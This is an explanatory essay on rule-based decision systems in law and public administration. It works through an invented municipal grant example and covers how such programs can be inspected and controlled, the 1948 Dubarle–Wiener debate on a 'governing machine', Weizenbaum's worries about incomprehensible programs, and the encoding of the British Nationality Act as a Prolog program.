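# Rule-based decision systems in law and government, and who controls them

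## What a rule-based system is and what controlling it could mean

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying if-then rules, written by people, to the facts of a case. Tax offices use such programs to calculate taxes, benefit agencies to calculate payments, and traffic authorities to issue fines. Law firms and legal publishers use them to assemble contracts and answer routine legal questions. Between the 1970s and the 1990s they were usually called "expert systems" because their builders hoped to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. According to *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019), Dutch tax and social security agencies redistribute more than 150 billion euros each year, mainly through automated processes of this kind.

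Whoever controls such a program partly controls who gets a benefit and who pays a fine. Control includes deciding what the rules will be, but someone may also be able to see how the program reached a particular answer, and someone may be able to stop or correct that answer. These can be different people, and understanding how their roles are separated requires knowing a little about how the program works.

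### How the program reaches an answer

A rule-based system keeps its rules in a rule base and the facts of the case at hand in a separate store. The inference engine is the part of the program that selects rules and applies them to those facts. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe a loop in which the engine picks a rule that fits the current facts, carries it out, adds the result to the facts and starts again. In the pure form of this design, rules don't call each other, and a rule affects the others only through the facts it adds.

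Much administrative software lacks this separation. Gordon, in *Legal Knowledge Systems*, traces the older practice to the tax and benefit programs of the 1950s, in which programmers mixed the law with the steps for processing a file. In the mid-2000s he wrote that the overwhelming majority of software for administering legislation was still built this way. Such programs also apply if-then rules that people wrote, but nobody can extract the rules and read them as a list.

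An invented grant will serve as the example from here on. A municipality pays it to residents whose monthly income is under 1,200. The system designer, meaning anyone who turns law and policy into the program, has written four rules:

1. If the population register shows an address in the municipality, then the applicant is a resident.
2. If the payments into the applicant's bank account this month add up to a certain sum, then that sum is the applicant's monthly income.
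3. If the applicant is a resident and the monthly income is under 1,200, then pay the grant.
4. If the applicant is not a resident, or the monthly income is 1,200 or more, then refuse.

Ana lives in the municipality and earns 900 a month. This month her sister has lent her 400.

An engine can work through these rules in either direction. In forward chaining it starts from the facts. The register entry triggers rule 1, the bank statement triggers rule 2, and the engine continues until no rule adds anything new. In backward chaining it starts from the question, which here is whether to pay the grant. It searches for a rule that answers this, finds rule 3, and treats each of that rule's conditions as a new question, which leads back to the register and the bank statement. Ana gets the same answer both ways, but the direction affects what people have to supply. Gordon explains that a conventional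 form collects everything that might be relevant, while a goal-driven program requests only what the question at hand requires. The saving is trivial with two facts, but MagOntslag, a Dutch program on dismissal law, contains over 2,000 questions, and no user ever has to answer them all.

The trace is the record of which rules the engine applied to which facts. Under backward chaining Ana's would run like this:

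- Goal: decide whether to pay the grant. Rule 3 requires residence and income.
- Rule 1 succeeds. The register shows an address, so Ana is a resident.
- Rule 2 succeeds. 900 + 400 = 1,300, so Ana's monthly income is 1,300.
- Rule 3 fails. 1,300 is not under 1,200.
- Rule 4 succeeds. Refuse.

Every step is valid, so anyone who accepts the four rules and the bank statement has to accept the refusal. If there is a problem, it is in rule 2, which counts the 400 Ana borrowed as income even though the law does not settle whether a loan is income. Ana must pay the 400 back, and a court might well hold that a loan is not income within the meaning of the statute. Her income would then be 900, and the municipality would owe her the grant. The court might also hold the opposite, since "income" has what lawyers call open texture, meaning that its application to some cases is unsettled.

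A designer would probably write the rule that way because it can then be fully automated. According to Timmer and Rietveld, a rule-based system can fully automate a decision only where the data are objective and available and the choices are binary. A total of payments meets that test, but a bank statement does not show whether 400 from a sister is a loan, a gift or her half of the rent.

Real traces look much like Ana's but are longer. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised physicians on infections, kept one for every consultation. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe it in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as a tree of goals, where each goal lists the rules the program tried, whether each succeeded, and why any failed. A physician could type WHY to see the purpose of a question, or HOW to see the grounds for an intermediate finding. If he asked HOW about a fact he had entered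 himself, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. Ana's trace also ends at what was entered, in her case the bank statement. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that MYCIN's explanations referred only to its rules and goals, and that the program held no justification for the rules themselves. So a trace can show Ana why her income came to 1,300, but not why the rules count a loan as income.

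### Learned systems, and advice as against decision

A system trained on data would arrive at a refusal by another road. Its designers would feed it thousands of past applications, and a training procedure would adjust the system's internal numbers until its outputs matched the past outcomes. Nobody would write a definition of income at all. If earlier officials had counted loans, the system might reproduce the habit without containing any line in which a reader could find it. Timmer and Rietveld regard this as the essential difference between the two families: with systems that learn from data it is often impossible in principle to determine how a given result came about. (Some learning programs produce if-then rules as their output. No person wrote those rules, so they fall outside the definition used here, though research on how readable they are bears on hand-written rules too.)

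How the program reasons doesn't determine who issues the decision. In decision support, the program proposes or calculates and a person decides. An automatic decision is issued without anyone considering the individual case. The same rule base can do both. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006), for example, examines a Dutch housing assistance program that processed 75 percent of applications with no human involvement. In the other 25 percent, an official took part at some stage, mostly by entering data on request. Nobody read any of the letters before they went out. An official who looked at Ana's file could telephone her about the 400.

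### Four senses of "inspect"

People who call rule-based systems transparent usually mean that someone can inspect them. Inspection may involve reading the rules, tracing one decision, running many test cases, or comparing the rules with the statute. A program can pass one of these inspections and fail another.

With four rules, reading is enough to find the odd definition of income. Larger rule bases are harder to check, even when each rule is clear. Suppose the municipality adds two more rules. One counts the parents' income when an applicant lives with them. The other, written so that carers can get a travel supplement, treats anyone who looks after a parent as living at the parent's address. Each rule is easy to understand and defend, but together they mean that a low-paid carer loses the grant because of her mother's pension, which neither rule mentions as a result. Rules with a total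 of 20 yes/no conditions fit on a couple of pages and allow 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. Checking them at one minute each would take almost two years without a break. This overstates the work, because some combinations cannot occur and many lead to the same result, but each further condition doubles the number of combinations.

Davis and King described this difficulty in an article first published in 1977. They wrote that even for very simple tasks, reviewing such a system's rules may not reveal its overall behaviour, because the reader has to keep all the current facts in mind and go through the whole rule set again at every turn of the loop. The order of the rules can also matter, and they mention simulation programs that behaved very differently when only two rules were swapped. In backward-chaining systems like MYCIN, the order is usually unimportant. Software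 can help by searching a rule base for contradictions and redundant rules. Ana's four rules would pass such a check, since a bad definition of income contradicts nothing else in the list.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether keeping rules separate from procedure helps. Gordon argues that a rule base is much easier to verify and maintain than a program that mixes law and procedure. Davis and King found ordinary procedural code easier to follow, because a reader of rules learns more about what knowledge the system may contain than about how it will behave. Both can be right, since a lawyer looking for the definition of income is better off with the rule base, while an official who wants to predict next month's refusals may not be.

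A stricter standard comes from research on machine learning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) considers a model transparent, in the strictest sense, if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies much the same test and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it. The argument depends on size, so it applies both to rules that people wrote and to rules that a program learned.

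Following the trace avoids most of this problem. Ana's trace is five lines long however many other rules the municipality has, because the engine records only the path it took. That path may still omit part of the reason. In an ordered list, a rule may apply only because an earlier one did not, and *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) works through a small case in which the conditions of the rule that fired are not enough to produce the result. A complete explanation must also say why the earlier rule did not apply. Even a complete trace does not help an applicant if the decision letter leaves out the reasoning. Groothuis checked 200 housing assistance decisions and found 16 that gave inadequate grounds. The program assembled its letters from standard blocks of text, and a few of the blocks left out steps of the reasoning.

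Testing means running real or fictitious applicants through the program and looking for answers that seem wrong. Testers may find the case of the carer and her mother's pension by chance, without having noticed how the two rules interact. Timmer and Rietveld call testing with numerous cases time-consuming and indispensable. Computing time is seldom the obstacle, since a machine can run a million combinations quickly, but somebody has to know the right answer for each one. A tester who takes the definition in rule 2 for granted will mark Ana's refusal as correct.

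The remaining inspection, comparing the program with the statute, is the only one that addresses Ana's complaint directly. It requires someone who can read both texts and is willing to decide whether a loan is income. The result may favour the program. Groothuis checked the same 200 decisions against the statute and the general rules of administrative law and found no error of content, which she attributes to provisions that were complicated but left no room for judgment. However, a sample of that size could have missed a true error rate of around 1.5 percent, or some 15,000 of the 1,031,000 decisions it was drawn from. Mariette Lokin's 2018 study of the Dutch tax and immigration authorities' programs, summarised by Timmer and Rietveld, is less reassuring. She found that designers often did not base their models on a direct analysis of the legislation, and that they had little or no contact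 with the people who drafted it.

Timmer and Rietveld write that complex rule-based systems may look like black boxes to lay users and may contain errors or biases, but that specialists will be able to track how they produce their results. This claim often comes up in defence of such systems. It is persuasive for the trace, and it probably holds for reading individual rules, provided that the specialist has access to them. It does not extend to predicting what a large rule base will do in untried cases, and it leaves open whether the rules match the law. The claim also rests on how such programs are built. Timmer and Rietveld's study drew on 15 interviews and their own professional experience, and did not test how well specialists follow a trace. Rietveld is one of the main designers of MagOntslag. The two concede that with many detailed questions it can be difficult in practice to show how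 an outcome arose. For MagOntslag, the developers draw up tables that set out every route to each outcome.

### Who might hold control

At least five parties could claim some control over Ana's refusal, and they would need quite different things to make the claim good.

The legislature could define income to exclude loans, which would settle the law but would not change the program. To control the program too, the legislature would need someone to compare the program's rules with the statute on its behalf, and to repeat the comparison whenever either changes.

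The system designer can quickly edit rule 2, but may lack the authority to choose between readings of "income", or may not even know that there is a choice. Gordon describes building a legal rule base as joint work between software engineers and legal experts. The designer would need such an expert available, and would need to hear promptly about amendments and court rulings. Where a private company handles the applications, Gordon expects the public agency to keep control by putting its own regulations into the rule base and using the program's explanations as an audit trail. The agency would then need staff who can read both the rule base and the explanations.

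The case officer who handles Ana's file could override the program, which means replacing its answer with another. To do so, the officer would need to see the trace, learn that the 400 was a loan, and have time to act. The officer would also need legal power to depart from the result and a screen that accepts the change. Discretion, the freedom the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes, would help only if the grant came with something like a hardship clause. Otherwise, the officer would have to be willing to say that rule 2 misstates the statute. People tend to follow a computer's answer even against other evidence, which is known as automation bias, and they can also miss steps that the program leaves out. In a second study, of 30 general assistance decisions in one Dutch municipality, Groothuis found 25 errors, 16 of them in tasks that the program supported only in part.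 For example, the program drafted the text of a sanction but did not help officials weigh the personal circumstances that the statute required them to consider, and they skipped that step.

A court can act only once somebody brings a case. It then needs the rule and the trace in a form that judges can assess, but the Dutch researcher Marlies van Eck, whom Timmer and Rietveld cite, concluded in 2018 that the decision rules are often not available in such a form. Annulling Ana's refusal also does not change rule 2, so the next applicant with a loan will get the same letter unless the ruling obliges someone to change the rule base.

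Ana herself would need a letter that explains how the municipality arrived at 1,300, since "income too high" gives her nothing to dispute. She would also need a person or body to hear her objection, and the time and confidence to make one. Dutch agencies often base their decisions on data from other agencies. Timmer and Rietveld describe how an error can be treated as fact at several agencies until someone corrects it, and how some living citizens have been recorded as dead. If the municipality passes 1,300 on as Ana's income, she has to find out which agencies received it and get it corrected at each one.

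## The idea of a machine that governs, 1948 to 1976

People were asking who would control a governing machine well before any agency decided cases by computer. On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and, according to the think tank Futuribles, a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. The article discussed *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in machines and living things that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published two months earlier. Towards the end, Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Wiener later translated the passage and replied to it, but his translation differs from the French in important places. *Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French critics of technology, reprints the original article in full.

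### Dubarle's article

Dubarle started from the large calculators American engineers had built over the previous ten years. One could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, a task that took a skilled person at least two days. He then listed other machines, some already working and some he thought feasible. They included machines to read print aloud to blind people, compile bibliographies from the world's libraries, predict an aircraft's position for anti-aircraft gunners, play chess, and handle all the operations of a postal cheque centre. All of them, he wrote, gather data, work methodically on a given problem and deliver a solution, which may be a piece of knowledge or a decision, and they carry it out if necessary.

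Dubarle asked whether such a machine could deal with people in large numbers. It would collect information, for example about production and the market, and calculate how the situation would most probably develop, given people's average psychology and the measures the government could take at that moment. (Wiener's English translation has "quantities which it is possible to measure" here, which leaves out the government's options.) Human affairs yield only probable values, so the calculation could not be exact and the machine would have to reason in probabilities. The calculators of 1948 worked deterministically, by fixed steps to one definite result. Wiener's translation can be read as saying that existing computers already reasoned in probabilities, which is the opposite of what Dubarle wrote.

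Dubarle used the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games to move from prediction to decision. In this theory, a game is any situation in which several players make choices and each player's result depends on all the choices. Dubarle argued that government resembles a game with many players, a lot of data and incomplete rules. The anti-aircraft predictor showed that a machine could forecast under uncertainty, and the prospect of a chess machine showed that it could find the most favourable decision, at least within limits.

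The governing machine would then make the state *le meneur le plus avisé*, which Wiener translated as the "best-informed player", though *avisé* is closer to "shrewd". The state would also be the only coordinator of everyone's separate decisions. If a grain merchant held back stock to drive up the price, for example, the state would foresee this and release its own reserves the same day, and the merchant would lose his money unless he sold according to the plan. Dubarle thought that every other player would face this choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation, and that the state could impose it without violence, just by playing well.

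Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The volume of information was one obstacle, but he worried more about whether predictions would stay stable. People react to the results of the game, and their reactions change its rules, sometimes very fast. In the grant example from the previous section, if the municipality forecasts how many residents earn under 1,200 and then announces the limit, some who earn 1,250 may ask for fewer hours to qualify. The next forecast has to allow for them, and residents may adapt again. Dubarle's own example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. This example is weak because a poll can also fail when its sample is poor.

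As far as Dubarle could judge, only two conditions would make prediction stable. The first was that most players remain sufficiently unaware of what is going on. Informed players would exploit this, and might even organise a way of paralysing the awareness of the masses. Wiener translated Dubarle's *inconscience* as "ignorance", which loses some of this meaning. The second was that people have enough goodwill to leave matters to one or a few leaders, who would hold arbitrary privileges for the sake of a stable game. In both cases the forecast holds because most people have stopped responding to it. Dubarle feared a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan, an all-powerful sovereign, look like a pleasant joke. As a practical step, he proposed only that the teams working on cybernetics take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

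Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but the article contains no derivation, and the claim that there are only two conditions looks too strong. A public forecast can also come true if it already allows for the public's reaction. The municipality could estimate how many residents will qualify once everyone has adjusted to the limit. This may be difficult, but it doesn't require citizens to be unaware or obedient.

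### Wiener's reply

Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and answered him. The quotations below come from a 1989 reprint of the second edition (1954). Steve Heims, who wrote the reprint's introduction, found the second edition more philosophical and less political than the first, and regretted the loss of some of the first edition's bluntness.

Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machines were far too crude to take control by themselves. Political leaders might also govern without them, using techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, where policy-makers applied game theory to military planning and propaganda.

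Wiener used "control" to mean direction. Johnson (2014), in *'French' Cybernetics*, points out that the French *contrôle* usually means checking and verification after the event. Dubarle's governing machine has plenty of control in Wiener's sense, but in his article nobody has the job of checking its decisions afterwards.

Wiener then distinguished two kinds of decision-making machine. One that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded". He compared it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants wishes exactly as spoken. A father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener warned that people should not let such a machine decide their conduct unless they had "previously examined the laws of its action" and knew fully that it would act on principles acceptable to them. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the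 bottle, because nothing obliges it to make decisions its owners would have made or would accept. He added that anyone who shifted his responsibility onto either kind of machine would find that responsibility coming back to him.

The two kinds can occur in one machine. A few pages earlier, Wiener separates constraints, which rigidly fix some of a machine's behaviour, from preferences, which make some behaviour more likely without excluding the rest. A chess program may learn tactics while the legal moves stay built in as constraints. Without those constraints, a learning program might change without notice into a machine for a different task. *God and Golem, Inc*, a later book by Wiener with a preface dated 1963, describes how such a program plays. At each turn the constraints leave only the legal moves, and the program scores each one and plays the move with the highest score. It learns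 if it adjusts its method to do better by some criterion, such as winning. A municipality could likewise use fixed rules to decide who qualifies and a learned score to choose which files an official should check.

The demand to examine the laws of a machine's action is harder to meet than it sounds because it has two parts. Reading Ana's four rules is enough to examine the laws. But to know that the program will act on acceptable principles, the reader must also foresee that people borrow money from their sisters. Wiener also doesn't say who should do the examining or whose acceptance counts. The municipal treasurer might accept a rule that treats loans as income, since it is easy to apply and reduces spending on grants, but Ana would not.

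### What carries over to fixed rules

Dubarle imagined a probabilistic machine that would estimate what people were likely to do and then pick the state's best move. A rule-based system instead applies what somebody has written, without estimating anything. The two are easy to confuse because both can be said to work with rules. Slides from COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, distinguish rules in the sense of norms, which become code, from rules in the sense of regularities, which lie in data. Dubarle's machine depends on regularities in behaviour, while the rules Ana's municipality wrote are norms. The item on his list closest to her grant program is the postal cheque centre, which he mentioned only in passing.

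Dubarle's fear that the state would outplay everyone else rests on prediction, so most of it does not apply to the four rules, which do not anticipate Ana's next move. But the municipality still has more information than she does, because it can see her address and bank statement while she may never see its rules. Dubarle counted the volume of data as an obstacle. That volume grew, but computers made it easier to handle. In a 1980 article for *Le Monde*, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's national school of administration, wrote that the average French person appeared in two hundred files. He added that slow offices had often let people escape regulations, and that computers were making this harder. He wondered whether people were losing a freedom or merely a convenience. Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted his article beside Dubarle's.

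A rule-based system does not need stable predictions to run. If some residents cut their hours to get under 1,200, the program will still apply rules 3 and 4 correctly, even though the council's budget forecast was wrong. Dubarle's remark that the rules of the human game change over time applies for a different reason, since the law changes and someone has to edit the program to match.

A rule-based system can work without Dubarle's two conditions for stability, citizens' unawareness and their trust, and publishing the four rules would not make any answer less accurate. But unawareness and trust both help a bad rule survive. Rule 2 will last longest if applicants never learn that it counts loans, or if they assume that whoever wrote it must have known the law. The system designer is a modest counterpart to the privileged few in Dubarle's account, and may end up defining income although nobody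 granted that power.

Wiener's worries apply more directly, since they depend less on how the machine reasons. A council can deny people a grant with four fixed rules as easily as with a forecast. "Literal-minded" also describes rule 2 well, since whoever wrote it wanted the applicant's income but got the sum of the payments.

Wiener seems too optimistic about such programs on one point. He thought that people had so far escaped domination because the machine could not take into account the vast range of possibilities in human life, and that it could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had practically vanished. That is plausible for a machine that has to predict what people will do, but a rule-based system can leave out every difference for which it has no rule. Ana loses the grant because the system has no rule for a loan from a sister, so the weakness that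 Wiener thought protected people harms her.

### The office as a machine

Wiener extended his warning to organisations that owned no computer. Where people serve as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are made of flesh and blood. He regarded government bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of this kind.

The comparison was an old one. In *The Government Machine* (2003), a history of the mechanisation of government work in the United Kingdom from the nineteenth century onwards, Jon Agar argues that mechanisation followed a popular picture of government as a machine, with civil servants as its components. He calls the general-purpose computer "the apotheosis of the civil service". One chapter concerns the Trevelyan-Northcote Report of 1854, which divided the work of the civil service into "intellectual" and "mechanical" labour. The aim was a more objective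 civil service that did not depend on allegiance to the party in power. Defenders of fixed rules can make the same case today, since a clerk who follows the rules cannot favour his friends. But somebody still has to decide which work is mechanical. Adding up Ana's payments became mechanical only because someone had first decided, perhaps without noticing, that a loan counts.

In France, the comparison also influenced how computers were designed. In *La machine à gouverner*, Mathieu Triclot (2010) reads Dubarle's article as a dystopia, a picture of a world administered completely by calculation. He argues that it also helped to define the computer in France as a tool for managing organisations, once readers had dropped the dystopia. He connects the article with the work of Louis Couffignal, who directed the mechanical computing laboratory at the Institut Blaise Pascal in Paris. Couffignal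 wanted to build a machine that would replace an office of human calculators and copy its division of labour, with several parts of a calculation running at once. He saw the machine's design mainly as a problem in the scientific organisation of work.

Couffignal's design was a poor model for a governing machine. According to Triclot, it had no stored program and no conditional branching, the ability to choose the next step based on an intermediate result. It therefore could not directly apply a rule such as paying a grant only if income was below 1,200. The project ended in failure in 1952. Dubarle's article also lacks the idea of a universal machine, a single computer that can carry out any procedure stored in it as a program. Triclot thinks Dubarle had in mind something more like the punched-card equipment of large offices, extended to everything.

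Triclot's account describes French thinking better than it shows that Dubarle's article influenced it. Couffignal had published his views in February 1948, ten months before Dubarle wrote, and Triclot himself traces the postal and bibliographic machines on Dubarle's list to that publication. Dubarle also soon lost interest in the political side. In the journal *Esprit* in September 1950, he wrote that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. The journal's editor, Albert Béguin, took up the warning in the same issue.

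The proposal closest to a rule-based system came from Lucien Mehl, a French jurist who later joined the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In late 1958 he gave a paper on automation in the legal world at a conference on the mechanisation of thought processes, held by the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London. He went from machines that process legal information to what he called a "law machine". It would answer a legal question by working from the law and the facts of a case to a conclusion, and unlike Dubarle's machine, it would not need to forecast anyone's behaviour. But someone would first have to put the law into definite statements, and with a word like "income" that can mean settling what the legislature left open.

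English solicitors were amused by the idea. The satirical magazine *Punch* ran a piece called "The Electronic Lawyer" about reports that engineers were considering designing a machine to give legal advice. Law Gazette's *Notes of the month* for February 1959 traced the reports to the Teddington conference. The editor wondered why one group of experts was promoting the mechanisation of thought when others complained that television was already mechanising thought too efficiently.

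### Programs that outlast the people who understand them

Wiener asked people to examine a machine's laws before they relied on it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to doubt that anyone could still do so once a program had grown large. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) described the programmer as a "creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". He wrote that no emperor had ever commanded such obedient troops. The chapter is about a type of programmer who builds large systems without documenting them. The computer centre comes to depend on these systems, though only he understands their structure, if anyone does.

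Even this programmer eventually loses control of his programs. Weizenbaum (1975) had written in *Partisan Review* that every change the programmer makes causes some part of his program to collapse, because its processes affect one another almost by chance.

The book's wider argument concerns programs that no single person wrote. An organisation introduces a program to help its staff with analyses and decisions. Programmers extend and patch it, then move to other jobs, and their successors add more. Meanwhile the staff arrange their work around it. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes Weizenbaum's observation that a computer becomes indispensable to any structure it is thoroughly integrated with. He feared that nobody would know any longer by what criteria the program reached its answers. He also feared that the criteria would become almost impossible to change, since any large alteration might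 bring down a system the organisation could no longer do without.

If he was right, an agency with a program of this kind could neither state its rules with confidence nor safely remove one. A legislature, by contrast, can repeal a section even when nobody remembers the reason for it, because the text is there to read and the rest of the statute usually goes on working.

Weizenbaum argued from experience and did not measure how common such programs were. Ronni Rosenberg took the question further in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), an MIT master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised and an IBM research contract helped to fund. Rosenberg cites an industry executive who considered incomprehensibility the most serious problem. This suggests the worry had reached the industry, but one executive's opinion does not show how widespread the trouble was.

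The argument is strongest for the older administrative software that mixes law with procedure. A separate rule base partly answers it, because people can still read the rules. Suppose the designer of Ana's program left ten years ago. Rule 2 is still there, but perhaps nobody remembers why. A successor who wants to exclude loans must also find out which other rules use the same monthly figure, and whether any of them depend on it including loans.

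## Statutes written as logic programs, 1977 to 1990

From the late 1970s, researchers in the United States and Britain tried to write law as computer programs in which, roughly, each rule matched a section of the statute. This would help the successor who wants to take loans out of rule 2. She could look up the section, see what the rule was for, and find the other sections that use the same term.

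In 1977 the American legal scholar Thorne McCarty described a program called TAXMAN in the *Harvard Law Review*. It applied rules of corporate tax law to the facts of a case. His next version, TAXMAN II, focused on reasoning from court decisions. In 1979 James Sprowl wrote about a computer that used statutes and regulations to draft legal documents. With a program of this kind, the user answers questions and the rules determine which text goes into the document. Timmer and Rietveld report that Sprowl's article is considered the first on rule-based systems in legal practice. McCarty's came earlier, so that is true only if an experiment in tax law does not count as practice.

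### The British Nationality Act as a set of rules

The best-known program came from Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how the group turned about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules. The Act had created several new classes of citizenship amid controversy, and the group hoped exact definitions might clarify some of the disputes. The Act was also convenient to work with because it was fairly self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, had no case law yet. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the rules in July and August of that year without expert legal help.

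She wrote them for Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of statements of the form "A if B and C". Prolog treats such a statement as a procedure for showing A by showing B and then C, a method called backward chaining.

Section 1(1) of the Act makes a baby born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 a British citizen if at least one parent is, on the day of the birth, either a British citizen or settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the program needs four rules for this, in which the letters stand for any person or date:

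1. X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1) if X's birth took place in the United Kingdom on D, D is not before 1 January 1983, and X has a qualifying parent on D.
2. X has a qualifying parent on D if some parent of X is a British citizen on D.
3. X has a qualifying parent on D if some parent of X is settled in the United Kingdom on D.
4. X is a citizen on a later date E if X is alive on E, acquired citizenship on D, and did not lose it between D and E.

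The article tries the program on Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The question is whether he is a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Without the complications of illegitimate and posthumous children, which the article also leaves out, the reasoning runs like this:

- Goal: show that Peter is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The user confirms that he is alive, so the program looks for a way in which he could have acquired citizenship.
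- Section 1(1) fits the place and date of his birth, which the user supplies. It also requires a qualifying parent.
- The user names William as the father. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot apply to him.
- Section 11(1) can. The user confirms that on 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, the older status, with the right of abode in the United Kingdom. He therefore became a British citizen the next day.
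- William is a citizen on 3 May 1983, so Peter acquires citizenship at birth.
- The user confirms that Peter has never renounced citizenship and that nobody has deprived him of it. He is a citizen.

As with MYCIN, the user can type "why" or "how". Most of the user's entries are simple facts, but "right of abode" is a legal conclusion under a different statute, the Immigration Act 1971. The group suggested that a human expert or a second program could supply it. In the example, the user just types "yes", so the program would treat a mistake about the 1971 Act as an ordinary fact in Peter's case.

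The rules were not easy to write, even though they stayed close to the text. The first version concluded only that someone was a citizen. The group then found that section 1(3) gives a right of registration to some children who are not citizens under the two preceding subsections, so the program also had to record the section and the date. Section 50 makes a man the father of only his legitimate children, and section 47 makes a child legitimate if the parents marry later. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so the group had to revise every rule with a condition about parents.

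They also had to fill gaps in the Act, which does not state when a person acquires citizenship under section 1(1). They assumed that it happens at birth. For abandoned babies they chose the day someone finds the child, because the birth date is hard to establish, even though they thought the text pointed to the day of birth. The choice probably harms nobody, but system designers made it for convenience, much as the designer of Ana's rule 2 did.

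### Missing proof, exceptions and the dead

The rules above include the negative condition that the person did not lose citizenship in the meantime. Prolog handles such conditions by negation as failure, accepting "not Q" when every way of showing Q has failed. This is safe only if the program holds everything relevant to Q. Ana's municipality uses the same method. Rule 1 is the only way to show residence, so if a clerk forgot to enter her address in the register, she would count as a non-resident and be refused under rule 4.

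The method works well for exceptions. Section 11(1) made certain people British citizens when the Act came into force, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. The program's rule for section 11(1) ends with the condition that section 11(2) does not exclude the person. If the program cannot show that the person is excluded, it treats the person as a citizen. (Catala, a much later programming language for statutes, builds this pattern of general rule and exception into its design.) Missing information helps the individual in this case but hurts her in the case of the forgotten address. The designer decides who bears the risk of missing information by choosing which condition to put in the negative.

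The provision for abandoned babies caused more trouble. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. If nobody knows who the parents are, a Prolog program that applies negation as failure throughout will search for a qualifying parent, fail to find one, and infer that the baby has none. It will then treat this as proof of the contrary and refuse citizenship to a child the section protects.

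The group fixed this by defining the contrary in positive terms. To show it, the program must identify both a father and a mother and establish that neither qualifies. If either is unknown, the attempt fails and the baby is a citizen. Complete rules for this would have had to cover every way of not being a citizen, which the group found impractical, so the program asks the user about each parent's status instead. If someone later traces both parents and neither qualified, the earlier conclusion no longer holds, but the group found no provision in the Act for withdrawing it.

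Kowalski returned to such problems in 1989 in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, with examples involving the minister's powers. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive someone of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. A programmer might write this as "if the minister has deprived someone, then the minister is satisfied". The program would then infer from any deprivation that the minister had been satisfied, and the prohibition would have no effect. Kowalski proposed adding the condition that the minister is satisfied to every rule that permits deprivation. Alternatively, the prohibition can stay separate as an integrity constraint, a statement that the program's rules and facts must never contradict.

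Two other provisions could not become ordinary rules. Under section 44, the minister need not give reasons for discretionary decisions, and the courts keep their power to hear cases about people's rights under the Act. Kowalski explains that they concern the context in which the law operates, and that no rule about who is a citizen uses them. A program can therefore determine citizenship correctly without containing anything about who may demand an explanation or review the result.

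Provisions about what would have happened are difficult for another reason. One passage in the Act covers people who would have become citizens if they had not died or renounced their status. Read literally, it would require endless speculation, since a man who died in 1982 might have emigrated or renounced his status had he lived. The group assumed that the drafters meant something simpler and had used the phrase to avoid repeating a long list of conditions. They wrote one set of rules for people alive when the Act came into force and another for people who had died earlier but had met the other conditions until their death. Sergot and colleagues call this approach extremely tedious and not entirely satisfactory. They thought the main difficulty was finding out what the drafter had intended, since there were several ways to program it once that was known.

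Discretion was easier to handle. Section 3(4) allows the minister, in special circumstances, to extend a period of twelve months to six years. The program has one rule for the normal period and another for the longer period, which applies only if the minister has decided to allow it. Someone enters that decision as a fact, so the minister keeps the discretion, but the program does not help determine whether he used it properly.

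### What the group claimed

"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" describes an experiment to test whether Prolog's logic suited legislation. Sergot and colleagues never meant to build a working service, and they state twice that applying written rules to individual cases is a much smaller task than simulating legal reasoning. By December 1983 they had about 150 rules running on a small computer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The complete translation had about 500 rules, and they had not yet moved it to a machine large enough to run it when they wrote the article. They tried the program on a limited number of real and invented people, and they do not report comparing its results with decisions by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for nationality.

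The group had greater ambitions for the method, which they thought could help people draft and test new rules before the rules took effect. The American scholar Layman Allen had suggested this use in 1957, and Home Office officials raised it when they saw the program in January 1984. The gap concerning abandoned babies is some evidence that the method could help in this way. The group also claimed that rules in this form are easy to understand and modify. Their own account casts doubt on the claim about modification, because once there were hundreds of rules, even minor changes were not always easy, and whether a change required a major restructuring was "largely a matter of luck".

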